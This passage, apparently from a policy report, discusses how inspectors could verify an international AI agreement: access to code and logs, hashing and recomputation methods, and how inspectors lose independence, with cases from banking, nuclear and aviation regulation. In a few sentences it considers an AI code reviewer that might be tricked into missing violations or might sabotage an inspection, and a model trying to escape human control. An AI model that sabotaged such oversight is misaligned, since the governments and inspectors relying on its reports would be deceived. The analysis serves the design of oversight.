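The company would then describe the folders and mark the sensitive ones, such as those containing the code that makes its chips run efficiently. The inspectors would ask for the reward code and everything that supplies text to it. The company might agree but hide the numerical settings, since the inspectors need to know whether the model's reasoning is used to calculate the penalty, not how large the penalty is.

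If part of the path ran through a covered folder, the company would have to give the inspectors another form of proof. It could let one inspector read that folder, or it could run a program, examined by both sides, to trace the text through the code and report whether it arrived. The inspectors would also have to match the code's hash to the one in the job log, to confirm that the company had used this version in training.

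A training log is easier to show in part. An entry might record that a job used 4,096 chips for 12 days, who started it, which data it used, its settings, and how its loss fell. Inspectors looking for undeclared training runs need only the number of chips and the time, so the company can cover the rest. They multiply the two to get about 1.18 million chip-hours and add that to the site's total. If the rule concerns safety tests, the company must also uncover the dates and the hashes of the checkpoints. A rule about permitted training data would require the names and contents of the datasets, which are far more sensitive. Negotiators therefore decide much of what a company will have to reveal when they choose the rule, before they discuss access.

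The comparison with chemistry fails in one respect because there is no list of forbidden code. The convention lists chemicals, so a laboratory can test a sample for those and ignore everything else. With AI, whether an experiment breaks a rule may depend on what the researchers were trying to achieve.

### Reading rooms, queries and memory

The private evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI already work on the companies' equipment. For the most sensitive material, a developer could add a reading room with no outside connection, where inspectors leave their phones at the door and cannot copy or print anything.

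Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *General Rules of Verification*, inspectors' papers have diplomatic protection, so the host may not search them. An AI company would be unlikely to accept this for handwritten notes on its source code. But if its staff read the notes, they would learn what the inspectors suspected and could remove the evidence. A better arrangement would be to keep the notes on site in a safe that needs two keys, one held by each side, and to let the inspectors leave with only an agreed form stating their conclusion.

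Inspectors could also query records without reading them. They would write a search, an employee would check that it was relevant, and a computer would run it on records whose hashes the inspectors already held. The inspectors would see only the result, ideally a yes or a no.

A single yes-or-no answer gives away very little, but a series of them can reveal a secret. Twenty well-chosen questions are enough to identify any whole number from one to a million, because 2^20 is 1,048,576. An inspector could discover a secret setting in that range by asking whether it was above 500,000, then whether it was above the middle of the remaining range, and so on. An agreement would have to limit the kinds of questions as well as the form of the answers.

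Scher suggests using an AI system to review all of a company's code and report only findings that concern compliance, for example that a file contains a new training algorithm. The inspectors would never see the file, but they would need to know that the system had reviewed the right code every time, that nobody could trick it, and that it was not trying to sabotage the inspection.

Inspectors can erase such a system's memory after a visit, but they will remember what they saw themselves. A company can limit what each person learns by showing inspectors different parts of a project. It can also restrict the most sensitive parts to one inspector, as chemical plants may. Beyond that, it has to rely on rules about what inspectors may repeat. The OPCW Preparatory Commission drafted procedures for handling breaches of confidentiality and plans for a commission to settle disputes about them. Such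 rules can deter an employee of a treaty body, who may lose their career for revealing secrets, including to the next company they inspect. They would do little to restrain a rival state's official, whose own government may order a full account of the visit.

### The argument that secrets leak anyway

Choussat and Khoja accept that whole-lab inspection would expose American companies to Chinese officials and Chinese companies to American officials. They think this would change little, for the following reasons.

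1. Knowledge about AI development already moves freely, because researchers change jobs, publish papers and discuss breakthroughs on company messaging systems.
2. Even a company that stopped this could hardly keep out a determined state, which can bribe or coerce employees, exploit software flaws, or plant spyware in equipment before delivery.
3. A country that raced ahead would therefore soon lose its secrets, and its rival's algorithms would catch up.
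4. Wide access for the rival's inspectors would thus cost little more than theft already does.

Researchers carry ideas between companies, but an engineer who moves from OpenAI to Anthropic does not pass those ideas to the Chinese government. Companies also appear to have secrets left. Anthropic removed evidence from METR's assessment because that evidence could speed up other developers.

Inspection could help a rival state even if, as is plausible, no company can reliably keep out a determined one. A state that can steal a secret may not have done so yet, and theft takes effort. A bribed employee knows only part of the work, a stolen file may be old, incomplete or deliberately misleading, and a spy who gets caught may cause a diplomatic crisis. Inspectors would have a right to current and nearly complete records, and could ask the engineers to explain them. They would also check that the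 records were genuine, which a spy often cannot do. If inspection reveals a method nine months before spies would have obtained it, the rival gains nine months.

Harack and colleagues' reasoning implies that the trade-off disappears only if spying can be expected to reveal all the extra information inspectors might see. Choussat and Khoja do not estimate how much of that information spies already obtain.

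Their argument is stronger on what a rival could do with the secrets. Better algorithms are of limited use without chips, and inspectors would count the chips under the agreement. During a slowdown, neither side could use the other's methods in a forbidden training run without risking detection. The leak would do the most harm if the agreement collapsed, because both sides could then use everything they had learned, and the side that began with better methods would have given away more.

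The argument also covers only trade secrets. It doesn't justify letting foreign officials read customers' data, or showing a rival an unfixed weakness that the rival's hackers haven't found, and it doesn't address military work. In the online discussion of Choussat and Khoja's article, one reader objected that classified sites would stay closed to inspectors. The reply was that a refusal would justify sabotage, much as states threaten nuclear sites that shut inspectors out. Most governments would presumably prefer a less revealing form of inspection to resolving a dispute about secrecy through sabotage.

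Better security would weaken the case further. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that US agencies agree on guidelines for protecting model weights from theft and that the United States prepare verification measures with China. The two are compatible, but as American companies become harder to steal from, Chinese inspectors would learn more secrets that Chinese spies could not get.

In an emergency, with both governments afraid of what the next training run might produce, losing trade secrets could well be acceptable. But the argument does not show that the loss would be small, and the loss is likely to grow as companies improve their defences. Choussat and Khoja themselves expect the United States and China to use the time gained from a slowdown to develop more sophisticated verification.

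A more radical option is to make some of the secrets public. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes a proposal under which the United States and China would first pause training, then let it resume only if all frontier companies publish their algorithms. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group behind the plan, calls this "total research transparency" in an interview with Rodriguez and Cox. Inspectors could then read training code without learning any secret algorithms. But weights, customer data and security weaknesses would still need protection, and any secret project could also use the published algorithms. The summary acknowledges that a pause cannot stop all such projects.

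### Methods that reveal less than a visit

Engineers are trying to build systems that prove a particular claim and disclose almost nothing else. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* gives examples of such claims: that a group of chips is only running models, not training them, that the model in use is one that passed certain tests, or that training uses agreed code and data.

One approach uses security features that many modern chips already have. The chip encrypts its work and issues a signed statement of which software it has loaded. This works only if inspectors trust the chip's designer and maker, and a Chinese inspector of American chips may not. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, these features give limited protection against someone who can physically tamper with the chip and are typically unsuitable for the largest models.

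Zero-knowledge proofs would avoid the need to trust a chip maker. They prove mathematically that a calculation was done correctly without revealing the secret data involved. Producing a proof takes vastly more computing than the calculation itself, but inspectors could ask for proofs of only a random sample of calculations. If a proof took a million times as much computing as the calculation, proving one calculation in a billion would add only 0.1% to the company's computing. If 3,000 randomly chosen proofs all succeeded, inspectors could be 95% confident that no more than about one calculation in a thousand was false. The computing needed for proofs has fallen over the past two years, and researchers at the workshop thought that proofs fast enough to keep up with frontier models were increasingly plausible in the coming years.

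Recomputation is closer to practical use. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes devices that hash all data passing through every cable into or out of a data centre, so that auditors can later check samples of the original data in a protected facility. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a related design in which the company and the inspectors each repeat the declared work on computers they trust and compare results, so neither has to trust the other's chips. The two results must match exactly, but AI calculations can come out slightly differently each time, for instance because chips add the same numbers in a different order. A researcher at the workshop presented a prototype that overcomes this problem.

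| Method | What inspectors learn | Main difficulty | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Which software and model the chips have loaded | Trust in the chip maker; physical tampering | Available, but typically unsuitable for the largest models |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | That a calculation followed an agreed program | Cost of computing the proofs | Research, with costs falling |
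| Network devices and recomputation | That sampled work produced the declared results | Exact repetition; guarding the equipment | Pilot systems |
| Power meters and similar sensors | Roughly what kind of work the chips are doing | Too coarse for detailed rules | Early experiments |
| AI review of code | Whether the code appears to break a rule | Errors, trickery and incomplete code | Similar tools find ordinary software bugs |

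The pilots are small. In August 2026, Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, was building a recomputation system on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a startup, was running a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment and publishes the results, including failures. A frontier training run may use 100,000 chips, and an intelligence service may help its owner cheat. In 2025, Baker and colleagues expected that states could probably evade the technical methods until researchers had made substantial progress. An agreement signed in 2027 would therefore have to rely heavily on people.

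### What people would still have to do

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as usable now, but labour-intensive and impossible to do continuously. Much of this work can be done without exposing secrets. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that the parties jointly watch what enters and leaves a data centre, as the Americans did at Votkinsk, and that inspectors install their own cameras inside. The cameras would point at the chips to show whether anyone had moved or altered them.

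Better technology would change inspectors' work, but they would still be needed. Someone has to confirm that every cable has a network device on it and that nobody has opened the device. *If you can't trust then verify* argues that rivals can agree to physical inspection but are unlikely to agree on a chip that both of them trust. On that view, the methods that reveal less still depend on people visiting the equipment.

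People would also have to interpret the results. When two hashes do not match, the cause may be a faulty cable or a hidden training run, and an inspector has to ask questions to find out which. Inspectors would also have to ask whether an engineer who approved 400 experiments in an afternoon had read them, because no device can detect that.

The chemical inspectors' practice of starting with the least intrusive method would suit AI developers well. Devices would run all the time. An unexplained result would lead to a yes-or-no query, then to a supervised reading by one inspector, and only then to interviews and a wider search. Companies whose records were consistent would rarely have to show their code to foreigners. But this order would miss violations that produce no unexplained result, such as a penalty mistakenly applied to a model's reasoning, so inspectors would also need the right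 to read a few randomly chosen parts of the code without giving a reason.

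## How inspectors lose their independence

Inspectors with every right of access discussed so far could still overlook a breach because they had adopted the company's outlook. This is a form of capture, in which an overseer drifts towards serving the interests or outlook of those it oversees. Embedded inspectors are especially exposed to capture because they need daily contact with a developer's staff to understand the work.

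Daniel Carpenter and David Moss use a stricter definition in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), under which capture occurs only when an industry deliberately and repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. They want anyone who alleges capture to show all of this, because a lenient decision can also come from honest error, too few staff or a weak law.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture from weak. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation, or with a completely new agency. Under weak capture, the industry's influence makes regulation less useful, but the public still benefits from the regulation. An AI inspectorate that ignored small breaches to stay on good terms with a developer, but would still report a forbidden training run, would be weakly captured. An inspectorate that certified that no such run existed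 while one was under way would be worse than none, because other governments, trusting the certificate, might keep to their own limits.

### How it happens

The simplest way for inspectors to lose their independence is to depend on a company's fees, which gives them a reason to keep the company happy. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed most where the company-paid agency probably had the most business to lose.

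The hope of a later job can have the same effect on an individual. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) found that credit analysts who went to work for a company they rated had inflated its ratings before they moved. Bank regulators may be different. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) found that more of them left for private jobs when enforcement was intense, which suggests that banks were hiring them for their knowledge of the rules rather than as a reward for leniency. The temptation would be unusually large in AI, where a senior engineer may earn several times an international inspector's salary.

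Relying on the company for information can weaken the independence even of inspectors who want neither its money nor a job there. They need its staff to explain logs, find the right files and make engineers available. If that help comes more slowly after every hostile question, an inspector may start asking such questions only when the matter seems worth the delay.

Inspectors can also lose their independence through sympathy, without any bargain. In a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book, James Kwak describes "cultural capture", in which regulators absorb the views of people they identify with, admire or know socially. Inspectors and AI researchers would often have studied at the same universities and have friends in common, and they might well share a belief that the company being inspected is the responsible one. This may not count as capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition, because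 nobody at the company need intend it, but it can still leave a breach unreported.

An international body can also fall under the influence of a government. In April 2002 the member states of the OPCW voted to remove its director-general, José Bustani, at the request of the United States, which paid about a fifth of the budget. American officials accused him of mismanagement. Bustani said the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention, which would have sent OPCW inspectors there while Washington was preparing for war. An international employment tribunal ruled in 2003 that the dismissal was unlawful and awarded him damages, but the organisation already had a new head. Whatever the motive, later directors-general knew that a large contributor could end their career.

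### Banks, a reactor and the 737 MAX

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had not done more to prevent it. Many of them worked inside the banks they watched. Beim's 2009 report described staff who deferred to the banks, feared contradicting their superiors and weakened their findings to reach consensus. One employee told Beim's team about seeing "the capture set in" within three weeks of starting the job.

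The New York Fed then hired more specialists, including Carmen Segarra, whom it assigned to Goldman Sachs in late 2011. Segarra concluded that Goldman had no adequate firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest. Her superiors disagreed, and the Fed dismissed her in May 2012, after seven months. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, which ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* reported on in 2014. The Fed rejected the accusation that it was soft on banks and said it had dismissed her for poor performance. A court threw out her lawsuit because the law she relied on did not cover her case, so no judge decided who was right about Goldman. The supervisors on the recordings are cautious, but a few meetings at one bank are not enough to tell how typical that caution was.

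The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had resident inspectors at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In autumn 2001 NRC staff suspected cracks in parts of the reactor's lid and drafted an order to shut the plant by the end of December for an inspection. The owner, FirstEnergy, asked for more time, and the NRC agreed to wait until mid-February. In March 2002 workers found that acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football through the lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold the pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. The NRC's chairman disputed this and defended the decision as technically sound on the evidence available. Some of that evidence was false, and in 2006 FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary admitted that employees had knowingly misled the NRC about earlier inspections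 and agreed to pay $28 million.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorised roughly 1,500 Boeing employees to check parts of the company's aircraft designs on the agency's behalf, with a few dozen FAA officials overseeing them. After two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, the majority staff of a US House of Representatives committee investigated. Their 2020 report found that Boeing had withheld crucial information about MCAS, the flight-control software involved in both crashes, and that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour. It also cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the FAA-authorised employees who responded said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting such pressure.

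An expert committee appointed by the US transportation secretary reached a milder conclusion in January 2020. It found the certification system effective and recommended keeping delegation, because the FAA could not hire enough specialists to replace Boeing's. Both inquiries could be right, since delegation may work for thousands of routine checks and still fail on the one system that the company has a strong commercial reason to present as a minor change.

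For an AI inspectorate, delegation would mean letting a developer's safety team, or its AI agents, search the logs and pass on whatever looked suspicious. Even honest inspectors might then see only what people or programs under the company's control had selected. At both Davis-Besse and Boeing, the company's misleading information and the regulator's leniency made each other worse, so it is hard to say how much capture contributed to either failure.

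### The Gujarat experiment

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives much better evidence about causes than these inquiries, which each explain a single failure after the event. Duflo and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator, which required certain factories to hire private auditors to measure their emissions three times a year. The factories chose and paid the auditors. An honest audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, yet plants reported paying an average of 24,000, and some auditors apparently invented their readings.

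The researchers took all 473 eligible plants around two cities and randomly placed about half of them under new rules for two years.

| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor? | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid? | The plant, about 24,000 rupees | A central pool, 45,000 rupees |
| Who checked the readings? | Almost nobody | Engineering colleges, which repeated a random 20% unannounced |
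| Did accuracy affect pay? | No | Yes, in the second year |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 6% |

The second measurements, called back-checks, usually took place within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which left the average payment unchanged.

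Auditors under the new rules reported pollution levels 50% to 70% higher than other auditors did. This was not because the new system attracted more honest auditors, since some firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more truthfully when the pool paid them. About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules were also polluting less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest plants made the largest reductions. They had the most to fear from an accurate report because the regulator punished extreme violations most harshly and could have a plant's electricity cut off.

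Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. Higher pay without back-checks would leave room for bribes, and back-checks would do little if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to get hired. They also found some evidence, outside the randomised comparison, that paying for accuracy helped in the second year. The old rules already included safeguards such as a limit of three consecutive years with the same plant and the threat of losing certification, but false reports were still common.

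The result should carry over best to facts about AI that a second team can measure again, such as the number of chips in a hall, the hash of a checkpoint or the score on a fixed test. The developer would have no say in who made the first measurement, and the inspector would know that someone might repeat it. The result should carry over less well to questions such as how likely a model is to try to escape human control. Two honest laboratories can agree on the sulphur content of boiler smoke, but no instrument measures that probability, so two honest teams could reach different answers. Paying inspectors to match the second team might then teach them to guess what it would write.

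The trial also provides little evidence about how sympathy for a client affects auditors. Duflo and colleagues cite Max Bazerman and co-authors, who argue that auditors deeply involved in a client's affairs find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. The trial shows that better incentives can overcome whatever ties the Gujarat auditors had, but those auditors spent only about three days a year at each plant, less time than an embedded inspector would spend with a developer's staff in the first week.

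### Gyges's case against METR

SE Gyges's September essay argues that most of these routes apply to METR. Gyges first cites METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some developers' staff. An accountant who had lived with or dated people at an audited company would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest. By that standard, Gyges argues, METR would probably have to withdraw from work on Anthropic.

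The essay also describes METR's financial ties to developers. METR takes no cash from them but accepts free tokens, the units in which developers sell the use of their models, and Gyges thinks these may be worth millions of dollars. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a large funder of AI safety work, paid for the research centre from which METR split off. According to Gyges, Coefficient Giving's main donors are investors in Anthropic, and its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. METR also received $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects this money was always meant for METR but admits having no proof.

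METR's policies address part of this concern. METR says on its website that accurate and impartial assessments are its highest priority, and that it reduces conflicts of interest where it can and discloses the rest in its reports. It refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies and lists a wide range of other donors. It also raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*, so no single donor is likely to control it. The tokens are harder to dismiss, since a developer could stop supplying them, but losing them would hurt METR much less than losing access to the models.

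METR also publicly criticized Anthropic in May 2026, when it reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR (2026) objected that the company had relied on a survey of its own staff with too small a sample and poorly framed questions, and had missed the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially. Together with the disagreement in November, this is strong evidence that METR does not simply approve whatever Anthropic writes.

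The best evidence of weak capture comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The report acknowledges that METR's need to stay on good terms with the companies affected how it designed the process, approached disputes over redactions and handled some unflattering claims. Even an evaluator that refuses a company's money depends on that company for future access. Few organisations under this pressure would admit it, and the admission helps readers judge the report, but they still cannot see anything METR chose to leave out.

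Gyges's last argument is that "capture" is the wrong word, because METR was never a regulator and Anthropic can remove it at any time. METR and Gyges largely agreed on this before the essay appeared. *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, an earlier post, quotes METR's statement that it had not meant to claim it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. Amodei, not METR, compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors. Gyges accuses Amodei of using this comparison to sabotage real regulation, but offers no evidence of that intent. Still, it is reasonable to worry that the comparison could have that effect. The arrangement passes Carpenter and Moss's test for avoiding strong capture if the public is better informed with METR inside Anthropic than with nobody there, but it might fail if legislators decide that METR's presence makes a regulator unnecessary.

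Other critics suspect bias in the opposite direction. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that some evaluators have been attacked for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good and has supported much research on AI risk. Someone with that background might exaggerate a danger, or trust a company because its staff share the same worries. An inspectorate that recruited only from this community would struggle to tell which of these was happening.

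### Accenture and the conflict-of-interest checklists

Two days after Gyges's essay, Anthropic announced a very different evaluator, Faculty, which is the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Faculty will test models and safeguards and assess alignment, and Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. Anthropic will pay for the evaluators' work directly. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Anthropic says in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better, but that neither exists yet.

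Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic's fees, but Faculty's managers might find it harder to lose their largest project. Accenture is also the biggest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and advises businesses on adopting AI, so a damaging finding about Claude could embarrass it in front of its own clients. In October, Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not hold equity in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture seems a poor fit for the requirement not to depend on the company, at least for the Faculty team.

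Apollo Research takes a different view of payment from METR. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators deserve fair pay for their work, as in older industries. The Gujarat trial gives this some support, because auditors paid less than the cost of an honest audit had little reason to carry one out. The problem there was that the factory controlled the payment.

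Transluce accepts donations from developers' employees and publishes the amounts. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. Transluce is now working inside OpenAI, so its largest disclosed tie is to its host's competitor. Goodfire also has a tie to Anthropic, which invested in it in April 2025 (Bak-Coleman, 2026, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*). OpenAI has since given Goodfire access to training runs. No public evidence suggests that Anthropic influences either organisation's findings, but OpenAI could easily use these ties as an excuse to dismiss a critical report.

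Bak-Coleman mainly criticizes AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations. Its checklist covers only whether evaluators work for the developer or a direct competitor during the evaluation, so it misses people who have just left or are about to join. The scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors about the previous 48 months. Citing METR's own disclosures, Bak-Coleman reports that one person on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job there, while the checklist correctly recorded no simultaneous employment. Readers could find the conflict because METR had disclosed more than the checklist required. An inspectorate would need a stricter rule, requiring anyone who begins such a discussion to leave the team that day.

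### Pools, bars, second teams and dissent

A pooled fund would fix the problem Anthropic admits to. Governments could charge each frontier developer a fee in proportion to its computing power, collect it in advance, and have an independent office assign the inspectors. Twenty inspectors at each of six developers, each costing $500,000 a year, would cost $60 million a year, less than METR raised in six months. Raising the money would therefore be easier than deciding who controls it. If the United States and China each paid half, either could close the inspectorate by withholding one payment, so the agreement should require contributions several years ahead and keep a reserve. It should also let a court or tribunal suspend the dismissal of the inspectorate's head while it hears the case, since Bustani won his case too late for it to matter.

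Pooled funding does not address the jobs inspectors might take later. US law makes senior bank examiners wait one year after leaving the regulator before working for a bank they supervised. That is short, since their contacts and knowledge will still be valuable afterwards, but a lifetime ban would drive away the people an inspectorate most needs. Beth Barnes of METR explains in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR has to hire people who might otherwise work for frontier developers, and competes with those companies on pay. A two-year bar on joining any frontier developer, with the inspectorate paying the person's salary throughout, might be a tolerable compromise. If 20 inspectors left each year, about 40 former inspectors would be drawing salaries at any time, at a cost of $20 million a year. The bar has to cover competitors as well, because an inspector could write a harsh report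 on one company to improve their chances of a job at another.

A ban on shareholding is easier to justify. Inspectors should sell any shares in frontier developers and their main suppliers before they start, including shares from an earlier job. Former employees of private AI companies may be unable to sell quickly, in which case they should delay starting or work elsewhere.

A second team, with its own budget and no social contact with the embedded inspectors, could back-check their work by repeating a random fifth of their measurements. If the inspectors had wrongly cleared five items, the second team would have about a 67% chance (1 − 0.8^5) of rechecking at least one. It could also plant false entries. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical argument for this method by the economist David Rahman, in which the employer secretly changes something and rewards the monitor for noticing. The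 second team would learn little if it relied on the same engineers to explain the same selected records, so it should use other evidence where possible, such as power readings or chip makers' sales records.

Protected dissent is probably the best remedy where a finding rests on judgement and cannot be checked by repeating a measurement. At the NRC, an employee who disagrees with a decision can file a "differing professional opinion", which a panel must review. After the 737 MAX crashes, Congress made it illegal for a manufacturer's managers to interfere with employees who do the FAA's work. An AI inspectorate could let any team member attach a dissent, signed or anonymous, to the team's report. Superiors could not edit the dissent, and every member government would receive it. If the New York Fed had worked this way, Segarra's opinion of Goldman's policy would have been on file with her superiors'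 reply, and outsiders could have compared the two without secret recordings.

A government could abuse the right to dissent by instructing its nationals to object to every unwelcome finding, and readers would soon learn to ignore the objections. Requiring each dissenter to cite the disputed evidence would make this harder, as would publishing how often each inspector dissents. Allowing dissent would not help if the whole team had come to share the developer's outlook, because nobody would want to object.

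## Rotating the inspectors

Rotation means moving inspectors elsewhere after a fixed period, called a tour, so that they have less time to adopt the developer's outlook. The term covers four different practices, each of which addresses only some of the ways inspectors lose their independence.

### Four kinds of rotation

| Rotation | Example | What it weakens | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|---|
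| Between sites | An inspector moves from Anthropic to OpenAI | Friendships with one company's staff, and the need for their goodwill | Hopes of a job in the industry; an outlook that both companies share |
| Between roles | An inspector stops reading training code and starts repeating other inspectors' measurements | Reliance on a few engineers for explanations | Friendships, if the new role concerns the same company |
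| Out of the organisation | An inspector's service ends after seven years | The inspectorate's own settled habits, such as deference | Hopes of a job in the industry, which become more pressing |
| Between nationalities | A Brazilian succeeds a Canadian | One government's hold on a post | Every tie to the company |

Making inspectors leave the organisation after a fixed term can make them more receptive to a developer's hints about future work. An inspector who must leave after seven years will need another job, while one employed until retirement can ignore such hints. An inspectorate that limits service therefore has more need to bar former inspectors from joining developers, and to pay them while the bar lasts, than one that offers careers.

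Rotating inspectors by nationality can ease distrust between governments, but it does little to prevent inspectors from being too close to the company they inspect. If a Canadian always led the team at one developer, other states might suspect that Canada had too much influence there. Appointing a Brazilian successor would remove that suspicion, but the successor might have just as many friends at the company.

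No kind of rotation changes who pays the inspectors or affects the managers above them. At Davis-Besse, the decision to let the reactor run until February came from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's offices, so replacing the resident inspectors more often would not have prevented it.

### Limits for inspectors, examiners and auditors

| Who | Longest stay | What happens next | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
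| Resident inspector at a US nuclear plant | 10 years at one site | Normally no return; an exception needs at least four years elsewhere | Objectivity for having a limit, recruitment for making it so long |
| Professional staff of the OPCW | 7 years in total | Departure, with some exceptions | The OPCW is a "non-career organisation" |
| Examiner in charge of a large US national bank | 5 years at one bank | Another bank or another job | Objectivity |
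| Lead audit partner of a US listed company | 5 years with one client | Five years away from that client | A fresh look at the accounts |

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency sets the rotation rule for examiners at national banks. The US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted its rule on rotating audit partners in 2003, after the Enron scandal. It wanted a new partner to look at the accounts afresh while the audit firm and most of the team kept their knowledge of the client. The European Union goes further by making listed companies change their audit firm, normally after ten years, though national governments may allow longer.

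The nuclear limit has the best-documented history, and it has only become looser. Callan (1997), in *Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity*, describes the early changes. The first limit was three years. The NRC raised it to five in 1981, when inflation and high mortgage rates made moving expensive and many inspectors were leaving. In 1983, it estimated that a move cost the average inspector about $7,700.

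The next increase, to seven years, began as a way to save the agency $1.75 million. The commissioners kept it in 1998 because of "the realities of the budget situation" (NRC, 1998). In September 2025 the commission approved a ten-year limit because the posts were still hard to fill, according to *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2025). In *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042*, Hanson (2025) pointed out that resident inspectors live in the communities around their plants and that the old rule forced them to move at least every seven years. The NRC (2026) has since written the ten-year limit into its inspection manual.

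The agency made each of these increases because of money or recruitment, not because of evidence that inspectors stay objective longer than it had thought. Callan wrote that the five-year limit appeared to have helped, but offered no measurements. In 2025 NRC staff told the commissioners that other safeguards would detect any loss of objectivity on a longer tour, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025). The same office had found the agency's guidance on tour lengths inconsistent, which it thought could damage public confidence.

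The NRC's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities* sets out the safeguards and defines objectivity as freedom from both partiality and antagonism towards a company. Resident inspectors spend at least a week each year inspecting another site. Their managers watch them at work once a year where practicable, and record their objectivity in an annual review. These precautions are sensible, but a manager who has known an inspector for nine years may not be the best judge of whether that inspector has become too lenient. Visits to other sites are also easily disrupted. In 2025 the NRC rated itself red on objectivity through diverse experience, which it attributed to a government shutdown.

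NRC's *Benchmarking* compared the resident programme with those of five other American agencies and found that none of the five was concerned about objectivity. Most of the Energy Department's facility representatives stay at one site for their whole career. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees safety at nuclear weapons sites, had recommended tours of three to five years but dropped the limit in 2022 because it cared more about keeping its posts filled. These policies show how agencies weigh objectivity against keeping posts filled when recruitment is hard. They are poor evidence that long stays do no harm, because nobody compared the findings of long-serving representatives with those of new ones.

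The five-year limit may also matter less than it seems. According to Callan, in November 1997 resident inspectors had been at their current site for an average of 1.4 years, and senior residents for 2.1. In a stable workforce, the average completed tour is at most twice the average time served so far, which gives about 2.7 and 4.3 years. Many inspectors must therefore have moved well before the limit. In the 1997 financial year, 39 inspectors (22%) left the programme, twice the rate of three years earlier. The NRC had more turnover than its rotation policy required, and much of it was among experienced inspectors the agency wanted to keep.

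### How seven years affected the OPCW

The OPCW limits inspectors' total service, so they must leave the organisation even if they have never spent long at any one plant. With about 100 inspectors and a seven-year limit, it must replace at least 14 a year on average. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say the limit causes a brain drain, and advise the designers of an AI inspectorate to learn from it.

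The member states have made one exception after another.

| Year | Exception |
|---|---|
| 2014 | The director-general may rehire former inspectors |
| 2017, 2019, 2022 | Member states renew this permission |
| 2023 | Up to 10 staff may stay for as many as three extra years, one year at a time |
| 2025 | Former staff may apply for a limited number of posts, with no more than 20 rehired in this way at once |

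The OPCW introduced the first exception for inspectors alone. A later OPCW vacancy notice required at least six years' experience in its inspectorate and limited a rehired inspector to three more years. When it renewed the permission to rehire inspectors, the OPCW (2019) called the practice "an important component for ensuring the necessary expertise" among them. The 2022 renewal was due for review two years later (OPCW, 2024).

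Member states took longer to agree on wider rehiring. Some delegations feared that bringing back former staff would further disadvantage under-represented regions, since each returning official takes a post that someone from another country might have had (OPCW, 2023). In 2023 the states agreed only to extensions in exceptional circumstances (OPCW, 2023). They accepted wider rehiring in March 2025. A former official should normally have been away for three years, may return only once, and may serve another seven years (OPCW, 2025). The member states will review the arrangement in 2027.

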